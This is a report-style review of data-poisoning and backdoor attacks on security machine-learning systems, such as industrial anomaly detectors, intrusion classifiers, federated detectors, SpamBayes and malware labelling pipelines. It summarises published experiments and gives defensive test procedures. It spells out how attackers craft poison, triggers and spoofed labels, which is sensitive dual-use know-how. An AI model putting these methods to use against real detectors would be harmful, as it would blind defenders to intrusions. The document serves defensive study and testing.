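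Even in the later results, poisoning the detector took a lot of work. On artificial signals, the attacker often needed more poison than there was original training data, sometimes several times more. The attacker also knew everything about the detector. When Kravchik and colleagues designed poison for an autoencoder and used it against a different kind of neural network, it hid the attack in none of the 70 configurations, although it reduced the detector's error signal by a comparable amount. Two autoencoders used together, one on short sequences and one on long ones, were also much harder to fool. Hiding one artificial attack took 8 poison samples against the short-sequence autoencoder alone, 5 against the long-sequence one alone and 62 against the pair.

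A recorded dataset also can't react to false readings as a running plant does, so the team repeated the experiment on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test case. The aim was to force a shutdown by falsifying a single sensor. The plant's control loops responded to every false reading, sometimes by moving other signals abruptly and sometimes by shutting the plant down before the attacker was ready. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how related signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. With these models, they successfully poisoned the detector for all four attacks they tried, using between 4 and 11 poison samples for each. Three of the attacks had raised between 73 and 276 alerts without poison and raised none with it. Alerts for the fourth fell from 349 to 71, all just before the shutdown and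 too late to help.

Those two models took hundreds or thousands of simulated runs. An intruder without an accurate simulation of the target plant would have to learn by trial and error on the real one, where mistakes are easy to notice. Kravchik and colleagues respond that industrial plants commonly face state-backed attackers, who could plausibly have detailed knowledge of the plant.

### Mislabelled attacks in water-treatment data

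A plant's training data can also be contaminated by accident. Someone exporting old records may get the dates of an attack slightly wrong, so that part of it ends up in the "normal" archive. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured how contamination affects 11 anomaly detectors, again using SWaT. Each detector trained on normal readings from 44 sensors and actuators. The researchers then contaminated the training data by adding randomly chosen attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal one, or adding a little random noise to some of the normal readings. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set.

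They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches (one minus the false-negative rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The detector in the first section's worked example, with a recall of 95% and a precision of 8.7%, would score 0.16. Like precision, F1 depends on how common attacks are. Attacks make up 12% of the readings here, so similar scores are unlikely on a network where attacks are rare.

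The table shows seven of the 11 detectors. For the last three, the scores at 1% are lower limits worked out from their largest losses.

| Detector | What it scores | F1, clean training | F1, 1% random attack readings | Largest loss in any condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around a reading, compared with around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
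| Angle-based detector | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| PCA | Remainder after removing the main components | 0.813 | at least 0.768 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each value, sensor by sensor | 0.771 | at least 0.764 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | at least 0.733 | 0.000 |

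The detectors that performed best on clean data mostly performed worst once the data was contaminated. Contamination of 1% halved the score of the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that processes readings in order, and cut the score of local outlier factor by more than half. In the full training set, 1% is roughly 2,770 readings, or 46 minutes of data at the plant's rate of one reading a second. An ordinary autoencoder's score fell more gradually, from 0.867 to about 0.566 with 10% random attack readings.

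Poisoning may affect the detectors differently because of how each uses its training data. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training reading, so five planted readings close to an attack are enough to make it look normal, whatever the other training data contain. PCA and the histograms summarise the whole training set, so a 1% addition barely changes the summary.

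The way Ozbek and colleagues divided the data may have exaggerated the difference. For every model except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned individual readings to training and testing at random. An attack reading planted in the training data could therefore come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps one second earlier. This reasonably represents an archive that contains part of an attack that later recurs, but the results may apply less to archives contaminated with unrelated attacks.

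The more stable detectors missed more attacks even when the training data was clean. PCA missed 31% of the attack readings and the isolation forest missed 42%, compared with 14% for local outlier factor. An operator with good reason to trust the archived data might therefore prefer local outlier factor, even though it is more fragile. Random noise in normal readings did little harm to any of the three, but the noise was small and did not push the readings in any particular direction, unlike the falsified sensor readings in Kravchik and colleagues' experiments.

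### Why PCA looks fragile in 2008 and sturdy in 2026

In Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment, a modest amount of extra traffic made PCA miss six times as many attacks. In the water-treatment benchmark, PCA's F1 score never fell by more than 0.045, even when the researchers added attack readings equal to 10% of its training data. These results are compatible because the two experiments tested different things.

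The biggest difference is the direction of the added variance. The chaff on Abilene added variance along the one route that the attacker meant to flood, and PCA is sensitive to that. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) therefore describe the attack as targeted in *Integrity Attack Case Study*. The random attack readings from SWaT came from many attacks on different parts of the plant, so the variance they added was probably spread across many directions and too weak in any one of them to rotate a principal component very far. Even the readings that Ozbek and colleagues chose because they were close to normal were not designed to exploit PCA or any other detector.

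The scores also measure different things. Rubinstein and colleagues counted missed floods on the poisoned route, whereas the benchmark's F1 score covers every attack in the test data. Poison that completely hides one attack but leaves the others visible might hardly change the overall F1 score.

The way the benchmark set alert thresholds also favoured PCA. After each contamination, Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold using clean, labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. If the contamination had shrunk the remainders that attacks leave, a lower threshold could compensate. The Abilene detector instead used a standard statistical limit, the Q-statistic, which is calculated from the variation left over in the training data, so poisoning can alter it too. Few operators have labelled attacks from their own plant, so the Abilene set-up is more realistic for most of them.

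The two detectors also differed in their data and settings. One kept four components of network traffic, while the other kept as many as it took to explain 90% of the variation in a water plant's data. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues examined a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbones and found PCA difficult to tune even without an attacker. A buyer who reads that a product "uses PCA" therefore knows little about how it will behave. Robust substitutes for PCA also exist, including the defence that Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Antidote*.

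None of these studies tested the 2026 version of PCA against directed poisoning. Its loss of 0.045 is a good guide to the damage careless record-keeping might do to a similar detector, but it is not an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do.

### A test for one's own detector

An operator can use ideas from all of these experiments. The test below runs on a copy of the detector and its data, never on the live system. For an industrial plant, it also needs a simulator if the process would react to false readings.

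1. Choose five to ten attacks that the detector has to catch, and write down in advance what would count as failure, such as missing any one of them or doubling the false-positive rate. Set aside a trusted holdout set, meaning verified examples that stay out of training and out of reach of the production pipeline.

2. Train the detector several times on the existing data, changing only the random seed. Record the false-positive rate and, for each attack, how far its score lies above the alert threshold. An attack that only just raises an alert will need little poison to hide it. The variation between runs shows how large a change has to be before it means anything.

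3. Add attack records to the training data as if they were normal, starting at 0.1% and going up to 10%. Retrain and test at each step. Keep recordings of the same attack together, either all in training or all in testing, and run a separate trial in which the planted records do come from the attack under test. Ozbek and colleagues' results suggest starting well below 1% for any detector that relies on near neighbours.

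4. Repeat the test with directed poison. For one chosen attack at a time, have a tester prepare harmless records that gradually come to resemble it, and admit only those that the current model accepts. Include whatever filters the real pipeline applies, since they may stop the poison or, as in the centroid model, remove the benign records that would have counteracted it.

5. Follow the real retraining schedule. The water company retrains weekly on 30 days of traffic, so an outsider who can alter 4.3% of the rows in a full window reaches about 1% by the first retraining, 2% by the second and the full 4.3% only by the fifth. Poison that fails when it arrives all at once may succeed in instalments, as on Abilene.

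6. Set the alert threshold in two ways at each step, once from the holdout set and once by the production method. A large gap between the two results means that the threshold is absorbing some of the poison, and that a clean set for choosing it would be worth the expense.

7. For each attack, note the smallest share of poison that hides it, and compare this with the share that each route into the training data allows. If 3% is enough, the water company's outsider can manage it alone. If it takes 12%, the outsider needs a second route or a smaller training set.

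*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, treats the same minimum as a necessary part of risk analysis. It estimates the minimum for three common methods, including local outlier factor, and compares the estimates with the number of poison samples needed on real test data. Such estimates can save some work in the fourth step. For other detectors, the measured minimum depends on the tester's skill, and a more skilled attacker may need fewer samples. It is therefore safer to leave a wide margin between the measured minimum and the number of samples a route allows, and to repeat the test whenever the features, the training window or the threshold changes.

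## Checking trained classifiers for backdoors and wrong labels

A supervised classifier learns from labels as well as records, so an attacker can mislead it without touching any traffic by making some labels wrong, which researchers call label flipping. For example, a detector might count the outside addresses each machine contacts in 30 seconds and set its boundary halfway between the average count for its benign examples and the average for its malicious ones.

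| Labels | Benign examples | Malicious examples | Averages | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 34, 42, 50, 58, 66 | 10 and 50 | 30 |
| 34 and 42 relabelled benign | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 34, 42 | 50, 58, 66 | 18 and 58 | 38 |
| 10 and 50 swapped | 6, 8, 12, 14, 50 | 10, 34, 42, 58, 66 | 18 and 42 | 30 |

Relabelling the two quietest attacks as benign moves the boundary from 30 to 38 addresses, so the detector misses a machine that contacts 34. Swapping one label in each direction leaves the boundary where it was because the two errors cancel out. Testing on a trusted holdout set reveals the damage only if the set includes quiet attacks. If every attack in it contacts 50 addresses or more, the poisoned detector still classifies them all correctly.

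A backdoor adds an exception to the boundary without moving it. Suppose the detector also records the gap between packets and uses a decision tree, which can combine rules about several features. An attacker adds a few training records with 50 contacts and an unusual gap of exactly seven seconds, all labelled benign. The tree may learn that a seven-second gap means benign, however many addresses the machine contacts. Ordinary test records don't have that gap, so the test score stays the same.

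### Which classifiers suffer most from flipped labels

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) compared four classifiers on three datasets of traffic from Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are networked devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. They retrained each classifier after flipping labels, injecting extreme values, making malicious records resemble benign ones, or adding artificial outliers.

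Label flipping did the most harm, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression, which draws one straight boundary, and deep neural networks lost the most accuracy. Random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, lost less. A random forest averages trees trained on different samples of the data, which probably dilutes the effect of individual wrong labels.

The paper does not give the share of labels flipped, so a buyer can use its ranking of models but can't derive a safe limit on flipped labels. Accuracy alone is also misleading here, since on one dataset the random forest had an accuracy of 99.3% but an F1 score of only 0.74 before any poisoning.

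Wrong labels also arise without an attacker. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) reports many previously undocumented errors in CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, two benchmarks used in much of the research on poisoning. York University's *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)* corrects inconsistent labels in the 2018 benchmark, particularly for denial-of-service attacks, by matching attack labels to the attackers' addresses instead of the times of the attacks.

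An operator who labels past incidents by time can run the same cross-check. Reviewing a random sample by hand also finds wrong labels if they are common. When 2% of labels are wrong, a sample of about 150 records has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabeled record.

### When the labelling tool makes the mistake

An attacker may not need access to the labels if the tool that assigns them is easy to fool. Košťál and Jureček (2026) simulated this with Windows malware in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They used automatic tools that alter a malicious file until a classifier accepts it as benign, and that try to preserve the file's function. They then added the altered files to the training data of new classifiers, as if someone had collected them and labeled them with a fallible tool.

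The experiments varied the share of altered files in the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and the proportion of those files mislabelled as benign from none to all, using 99 classifiers for each of two malware collections. In the collection sorted by malware family, a classifier trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered files held back for testing. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and were all labelled benign, the miss rate rose to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, and fell only to 0.991 when altered files made up 20% of the training data.

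The same files helped the classifier when they were labelled correctly. With up to 10% of them mislabelled, it generally missed fewer altered files than before. Once the proportion reached 20%, the classifier missed more at every dose. A team that adds new malware to its training data therefore needs to know how accurately its labelling tool labels altered files, because it may be much less accurate on them than it is in general.

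The exact figures may not carry over to other data. The family collection contained many similar files, and a classifier trained on it found only 28% of the malware in the other collection. That collection, sorted by malware type, had a miss rate of 72.9% before any poisoning and tolerated somewhat more mislabelling. Even so, the experiment suggests a useful test for the water company's file classifier, which learns from antivirus labels: keep a set of altered malware with verified labels out of training and report its miss rate separately. (Wrong labels can also turn harmless files into malicious ones, which causes false alarms instead.)

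### A corrupted replay buffer

Some detectors learn about new attacks without retraining on all their old data. A neural network updated only on new examples tends to forget earlier ones, so these detectors keep a small store of past examples, called a replay buffer, and mix it into each update. Anyone who corrupts the buffer can influence every later update that uses it.

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) attacked such a buffer in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. Their detector learned benign traffic and seven kinds of attack from CICIDS2017 in four stages, two classes at a time. The buffer kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples in each class. The attacker could rewrite the buffer but had no access to the model.

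In one trial, the researchers changed every label stored in the buffer to a wrong one. With a buffer that kept 1% of old data, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053, no better than the 0.0052 scored by a detector with no buffer. By the last stage, the training set contained roughly 6,800 mislabelled examples from the buffer and 3,545 new ones, so about two-thirds of the training examples were mislabelled. The trial doesn't measure how flipping only a few labels would affect accuracy.

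Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor by changing the timing features of some stored examples and labelling them benign. Accuracy stayed at 0.9992 with the 1% buffer and 0.9776 with the 10% buffer. In six of nine combinations of buffer size and stage, they estimated that between 95% and 100% of attack flows with the trigger passed as benign. The other three estimates were impossible, at 150% to 220%. The researchers had compared the errors of poisoned and clean models instead of counting triggered flows directly, so unrelated errors inflated some of the results. The six plausible figures come from the same method, so they are best treated as approximate.

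Macro-F1, an ordinary score that averages the F1 scores for all eight classes, did give some warning. It fell from 0.9957 to 0.9679 with the 1% buffer and to 0.8933 with the 10% buffer. Macro-F1 gives rare attacks the same weight as benign traffic, so it can reveal a problem with one of them. But one class had only two test flows, so a single ordinary mistake could also move the score. Comparing the buffer with a protected copy would be more reliable, since stored examples should not change between updates.

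### Backdoors made from correctly labelled traffic

Most outsiders don't have enough access to rewrite a buffer. Severi and colleagues studied clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can only add valid traffic and cannot control its labels.

The attacker works out which features most influence the classifier and looks for a pattern in them that extra connections can produce. The attacker then adds those connections to traffic that the defenders will label benign. If the retrained classifier links the pattern to benign behaviour, malicious traffic with the same pattern may go undetected. Checking the labels won't expose the attack because the added traffic is harmless and therefore correctly labelled.

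The main tests used traffic from the Neris botnet, a network of infected computers, recorded at a university. An attack succeeded when the poisoned model classified a malicious row containing the trigger as benign, although a clean model had caught the original row. Against gradient boosting, the success rate reached up to 0.7 with 0.1% of the training data poisoned and exceeded 0.8 with 0.5%. A neural network was generally more resistant. Against it, the full trigger had a success rate of about 0.7, and a version with fewer connections had a rate of about 0.4. However, a third version, generated to resemble normal traffic, exceeded 0.7 with relatively few connections.

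How the classifier represented traffic mattered more than the choice between those two models. When the neural network used features from an autoencoder instead of hand-chosen totals and counts, the attack's success rate was 0.013 with 0.5% poisoned data and 0.066 with 1%. It took 10% to reach 0.634, even though the trigger filled half of each block of 100 connections. This difference is reasonable to consider when choosing between two classifiers, although the evidence comes from one botnet.

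An outsider could easily poison 0.5% of the training data. If the water company trained a supervised classifier on 2 million rows, the attacker would need to alter 10,000 of them. At one row per 30-second window, that would take about three and a half days on a single port. The defenders would still have to label those rows benign, and the attacker may have to make many connections to alter one row.

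The poisoned rows were hard to find afterwards. When they made up 1% of the training set, Severi and colleagues searched for them with an isolation forest trained on clean data, and its F1 score stayed below 0.02. On clean test data, the backdoored classifiers' F1 scores changed by less than 0.037 on average, which an operator could easily attribute to ordinary variation between training runs.

The attacker in these experiments had one unusual advantage, a labelled sample of traffic from the same network. But the attacker didn't need to query the defenders' classifier, because estimating the important features from that sample worked about as well on average.

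### A backdoor from about 130 flows

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) at the defence company Thales report effective backdoors with far less poison, 0.001% of the training data. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of about 16.2 million flows, each summarising a connection in more than 80 features. They used 80% of the dataset for training, so 0.001% is roughly 130 flows, or slightly fewer after they removed invalid records.

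The backdoor's effectiveness depended on the attack and the trigger. For brute-force attacks, which guess passwords, the success rate in the paper's detailed results was 0.28 with 0.001% of flows poisoned, 0.79 with 0.002%, and 1.00 with 0.005%, or about 650 flows. Other triggers needed fewer poisoned flows. When the researchers altered two packet-rate features together, average success across four kinds of attack approached 1.0 even at the lowest shares they tried. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 0.97 in the two-feature tests.

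The attacker in Spelter and colleagues' study can influence only part of the training data and can't look inside the model. The experiments changed one or two features in flow records, which would be hard for an outsider to do by sending traffic. For example, a flow's packet rate is its number of packets divided by its duration, so making the flow last longer also lowers its rate unless the number of packets rises too. A record with only one altered feature is more likely to come from somebody who can edit the stored table or who publishes the dataset.

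This may explain part of the gap between Thales's 0.001% and the 0.5% in Severi and colleagues' study. The studies also used different data and models, so the 500-fold difference doesn't measure how much write access helps.

Random checks are impractical when poisoned flows are rare. If one flow in 100,000 is poisoned, a reviewer would have to examine about 300,000 flows to have a 95% chance of finding even one that is poisoned. Spelter and colleagues therefore examine the trained model instead.

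### Testing the model one feature at a time

Their diagnostic looks for a feature that turns attacks benign more easily than it should. It has five steps:

1. Take a set of attack flows and change one feature at a time, leaving the others alone. Try adding an amount to the feature, replacing it with a fixed value, and replacing it with values from benign flows.
2. Record the share of flows that turn benign and the smallest change that turns a chosen share of them, such as 80%.
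3. Build a baseline by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's behaviour. The baseline has the same design as the suspect model but learns normal behaviour from a small set of trusted data. Repeat the first two steps on it.
4. For each feature, calculate how far the two models differ in the smallest change needed and in the share of flows that turn benign. Divide each difference by the largest one found for any feature, to get d and s. Rank the features by (d + s + √(d² + s²)) / 3.
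5. Investigate the features at the top, then clean the training data or prune the model.

The baseline is necessary because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When the researchers poisoned the rate of packets in the reply direction, the search on the suspect model alone ranked that feature 21st. After the comparison with the baseline, the feature ranked first with a score of 0.986.

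The table gives the three highest scores in two other tests.

| Poisoned feature | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | Flow duration, 1.070 | Shortest active period, 0.667 | Variation in packet gaps, 0.527 |
| Total time between reply packets | Reply packets per second, 0.914 | Total time between reply packets, 0.889 | Longest gap between reply packets, 0.667 |

In the flow-duration test, the method clearly found the right feature. The feature's smallest-change difference was the largest of all, so d = 1. Its other difference was 0.1625, compared with a maximum of 0.1850, so s = 0.88, and the formula gives 1.07.

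In the test on time between reply packets, the poisoned feature ranked second, only 0.025 below the top score. The top two features both depend on the timing of the same packets, which may be why the method ranked them in the wrong order. An operator who acted only on the top result would have looked for poison in the wrong feature, so it makes sense to investigate several of the highest-scoring features, especially when their scores are close.

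Once the operator has identified a likely trigger, the most direct remedy is to delete or correct the matching training records and train a new model. If the original training data is unavailable, the operator can look for neurons that respond differently when the trigger is present and set their weights to zero, starting with the most suspicious. The operator then trains the pruned model briefly on new, clean data.

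For brute-force attacks, pruning had these effects:

| Share poisoned | Approximate flows | Success before pruning | Success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002% | 260 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.005% | 650 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.010% | 1,300 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.050% | 6,500 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Pruning nearly always removed the backdoor, but at a poisoning share of 0.005%, about a quarter of triggered attacks still got through. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the smallest share at which the backdoor had reached full strength. The result could also be a quirk of one training run. Either way, the operator needs to repeat the trigger test after pruning.

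### What the diagnostic can miss

The search changes one feature at a time, so it may miss a trigger that works only when several features change together. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several features can weaken the signal from each. Their attacks on pairs of features were very effective, but they report rankings only for single-feature triggers. Searching every pair among 80 features would mean testing 3,160 combinations, and a trigger can involve more than two features.

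The ranking also can't establish whether a backdoor exists. The method divides by the largest difference, so some feature will always score at least 0.667 unless the two models respond identically. Even a clean model will therefore have a feature that looks suspicious. To account for this, an analyst can train several models on trusted data alone, compare them with the baseline, and measure how large the differences get before the division. A suspect model is worth investigating if its differences are clearly larger.

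The trusted data must be clean. If they contain the same poison, the baseline may learn the same backdoor, and the difference between the models will shrink. The operator also has to choose which wrong output to look for. Spelter and colleagues searched for triggers that make the classifier label attacks as benign, so finding a trigger that disguises one kind of attack as another would take a separate search. They tested the method on one dataset and one family of neural networks.

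In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each feature contributes to the network's decision on each record. They group records with similar contributions and look for a group in which one feature has an unusually strong effect. An analyst then decides whether the pattern is malicious or a quirk of the data. The researchers remove a backdoor by deleting the connections through which the trigger enters the network.

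This method doesn't need a trusted baseline, but it does need data that contain the trigger. In the researchers' experiments, having the trigger in 1% of the records was enough. The smallest share in the Thales headline is a thousandth of that, and the method might not form a separate group from so few records. It also works only on certain neural networks, not on the gradient-boosted trees that Severi and colleagues found easiest to poison. Høyheim and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors, so a clean result from either method should reduce suspicion but not end it.

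### Poisoned updates in federated training

In federated training, each partner can poison its own data before sending the coordinator an update, but flipped labels may do little damage. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites evidence that combining updates can dilute the effect of mislabelled data. In an image test in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an attack meant to make the model mistake circles for doughnuts had no effect even when half the partners were malicious. The attack worked only when the malicious partners relabelled most of the circles in the whole training set.

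Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested label flipping on an intrusion detector shared by three partners. Each partner trained 100 decision trees on its own part of CICIDS2017, and the combined detector took a majority vote. One partner flipped up to 60% of its labels, but the shared detector's accuracy never fell below 0.9994, because the 200 trees trained on unflipped labels outvoted the other 100. The result depends on the vote and may not apply to systems that average the partners' parameters.

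The malicious partner could be identified by testing its own model on a shared test set. The model's accuracy fell from 0.9996 to 0.9765 with 40% of labels flipped and to 0.8433 with 60%. Even 0.8433 is poor, because a model that never raised an alert would score around 80% on this dataset. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was still 0.9982, so a coordinator might miss an attacker who flips only that many. These figures come from a single run.

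Backdoors are more worrying. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, reports experiments with 10 to 500 partners, each with 82 training records from the UNSW-NB15 dataset. Malicious partners added a trigger to their records and labelled them benign. After 100 rounds, the average success rates were as follows:

| Share of partners that were malicious | Attack success rate |
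|---|---|
| 10% | About 63–65% |
| 20% | About 96–100% |
| 30% or more | Above 99% |

Accuracy on ordinary records fell as the number of malicious partners grew. When 40% of partners were malicious, accuracy dropped by 3.8 to 6.2 percentage points from a starting level of about 83–84%, so a careful attacker would probably use fewer.

Poisoning accounts for only part of the success. In a separate test, Merzouk found that changing one connection-state feature let more than 64% of attacks through even when no partner had poisoned anything. Poisoning raised this to 99.99%. To measure a backdoor's effect, an auditor therefore needs to try the same trigger on a clean model and compare the results.

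The water company shares its network model with four other utilities, so one compromised partner would be 20% of the group. If they shared a supervised classifier instead of an anomaly detector, Merzouk's results suggest that one partner might be able to plant a reliable backdoor, although the experiments didn't include groups as small as five. Muallem and colleagues' accuracy check might not catch it, because a backdoored model can score normally on clean records. A coordinator with trusted data could also run the feature-by-feature test on each partner's model before combining the models.

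## Poisoning that makes a detector raise false alarms

Some attackers want a detector to raise more alarms. An intruder may hope that the alert about a real break-in goes unnoticed among thousands of false ones, or that the operator gives up on the tool and switches it off. A software company might want security products to block a competitor's app. If software acts on alerts automatically, false alarms can also cut legitimate customers off from a service. In these last two cases, the attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the false alarm itself causes the harm.

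### The cost in analysts' hours

The first section's worked example has 1,000,000 events a day. Suppose poisoning raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% and changes nothing else. The table assumes that two analysts each work eight hours, take alerts in random order, and spend five minutes reviewing each one. The five minutes is a guess that a real team should replace with its own figure.

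| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Real alerts a day | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Hours needed to review every alert | about 91 | about 841 |
| Real alerts the two analysts reach | about 17 | about 2 |

The poisoned detector still catches 95% of the malicious events, so testing it only on attacks would not reveal the problem. Analysts who merge duplicate alerts or start with the highest-scoring ones will do better than the last row suggests, unless the poisoning has also given benign events high scores.

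An operator can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. Google's reverse-shell pipeline adjusts its threshold to meet a target number of tickets, so it might raise the threshold automatically. Its analysts would then see no surge in alerts, but fewer of the alerts would be real. If software blocks every flagged connection instead, nobody has to spend 841 hours on reviews, but about 10,000 legitimate connections fail every day.

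### Junk traffic and corrupted training

An attacker can also cause false alarms without tampering with training, by sending a trained detector junk that looks malicious. Kloft and Laskov call this a "red herring" attack. It also works on hand-written rules. Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues point out in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* that anyone who knows a product's signatures can overload it with synthetic traffic that matches them, so commercial vendors usually keep their signatures secret.

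Flooding a detector with junk traffic triggers alerts only while the attacker keeps sending it, and the operator may be able to filter it out because it is the attacker's own traffic. A poisoned model flags ordinary users' traffic until somebody installs a clean model. A saved copy of an older model can help the operator tell which has happened, because it would also flag the junk but not the ordinary traffic that a poisoned model has learned to flag.

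A flood of junk alerts can poison a detector that learns from analysts' verdicts. When analysts close thousands of these alerts as false alarms, they label that kind of traffic benign, and the next model may miss a real attack that resembles it. Poison meant to hide an attack can also cause false alarms, which is why capping the false-positive rate helps protect a centroid detector.

### Worm filters and SpamBayes

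In the mid-2000s, researchers were building programs that looked for new worms and wrote signatures to block them without waiting for an analyst. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) set out to show that these programs were vulnerable to what they called an allergy attack, in which an attacker makes the program write signatures that match normal traffic, so that the network's own filter blocks its users.

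*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, summarises an attack on Autograph, which infers blocking rules from the traffic of suspicious machines. The attacking machine first does something that makes Autograph mark it as suspicious, then sends traffic similar to legitimate requests. The resulting rules block the legitimate requests too. Testing each new rule against a store of known normal traffic protects only traffic that resembles the store, and new legitimate traffic may not, because websites change all the time.

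Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter themselves in 2008. SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads, gives every word a score between 0 and 1. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the raw score is

s / (s + h).

SpamBayes adjusts this score for rare words, combines the scores of the most informative words in a message, and labels the message legitimate, spam or "unsure".

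The attacker sends messages full of words that legitimate mail is likely to contain. The recipients correctly label these messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat the words as signs of spam. In a training set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and two spam messages has a raw spam score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.83. The same attack raises the score of a word that occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages from 0.09 to only 0.23, so the attack does most of its damage through less common words.

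When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the poisoned filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages used 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. Nelson and colleagues think most people would find such a filter useless and switch it off, which would let the spammer's advertisements through.

The 1% figure makes the attack look subtler than it was, because each attack message contained a whole dictionary. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, but the attacker could then have used a shorter list of well-chosen words.

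The same method can block one particular message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competing bid, so he sends the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. They tested this on 20 target messages with an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

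They also tested a defence that measures how each new message changes the filter's accuracy and refuses to train on messages that lower it a lot. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It couldn't pick out the messages aimed at a single bid, because those affect how the filter treats a message that hasn't arrived yet and may hardly change its accuracy on existing mail.

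### How an antivirus verdict becomes a training label

In label spoofing, an attacker alters harmless files so that the tools used to label training data flag them as malicious. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) studied this with Android apps in *Trust under siege*. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus engines, and people who build training sets typically label a file malicious when more than a set number of engines flag it.

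Many engines rely on signatures and flag a file that contains a fragment of known malware, even if the fragment can't do anything. An attacker can therefore add an inert fragment to a harmless app and upload the result. The engines flag the app, the dataset builder records it as malware, and the next classifier trains on the wrong label.

Lan and colleagues put the fragment in a part of the app that three well-known feature extraction methods ignore. The classifier's input is then the same as for the original app, and only the label differs. A classifier can learn from such examples only that the features of harmless apps are signs of malware.

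The error arises when an antivirus engine reports a known malicious fragment and somebody else treats that report as proof that the whole app is malware. The engine's report is arguably right. The attack doesn't target the engines, and Lan and colleagues don't assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal uploads.

To check that engines would react as expected, the researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each. As a control, the team unpacked and repacked 20,284 apps without adding a fragment, and no engine flagged any of them, so the fragments had caused the verdicts rather than the repacking. VirusTotal deleted the altered apps at the researchers' request.

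They simulated the rest of the attack to avoid polluting public data. They therefore showed how to obtain the false labels and how such labels affect a classifier, but not that a commercial training pipeline would collect the files.

### The damage to five classifiers

The main experiment used about 40,000 apps, half of them malware and half benign apps from the Google Play store. Lan and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the apps and tested on the rest, repeating the split ten times. They tried three sets of features: Drebin, which records permissions, program calls and network addresses; MaMaDroid, which models the order of program calls; and MalScan, which analyses the network of calls between functions. They then relabelled some of the benign training apps as malware, and a poisoning rate of 1% meant relabelling 328 apps.

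The first three columns of figures show the share of malware caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The last three show the false-positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of malware for the Drebin classifiers and 90% for the random forests.

| Classifier | Caught, clean | Caught, 1% poison | Caught, 10% poison | False positives, clean | False positives, 1% poison | False positives, 10% poison |
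|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Drebin, gradient boosting | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
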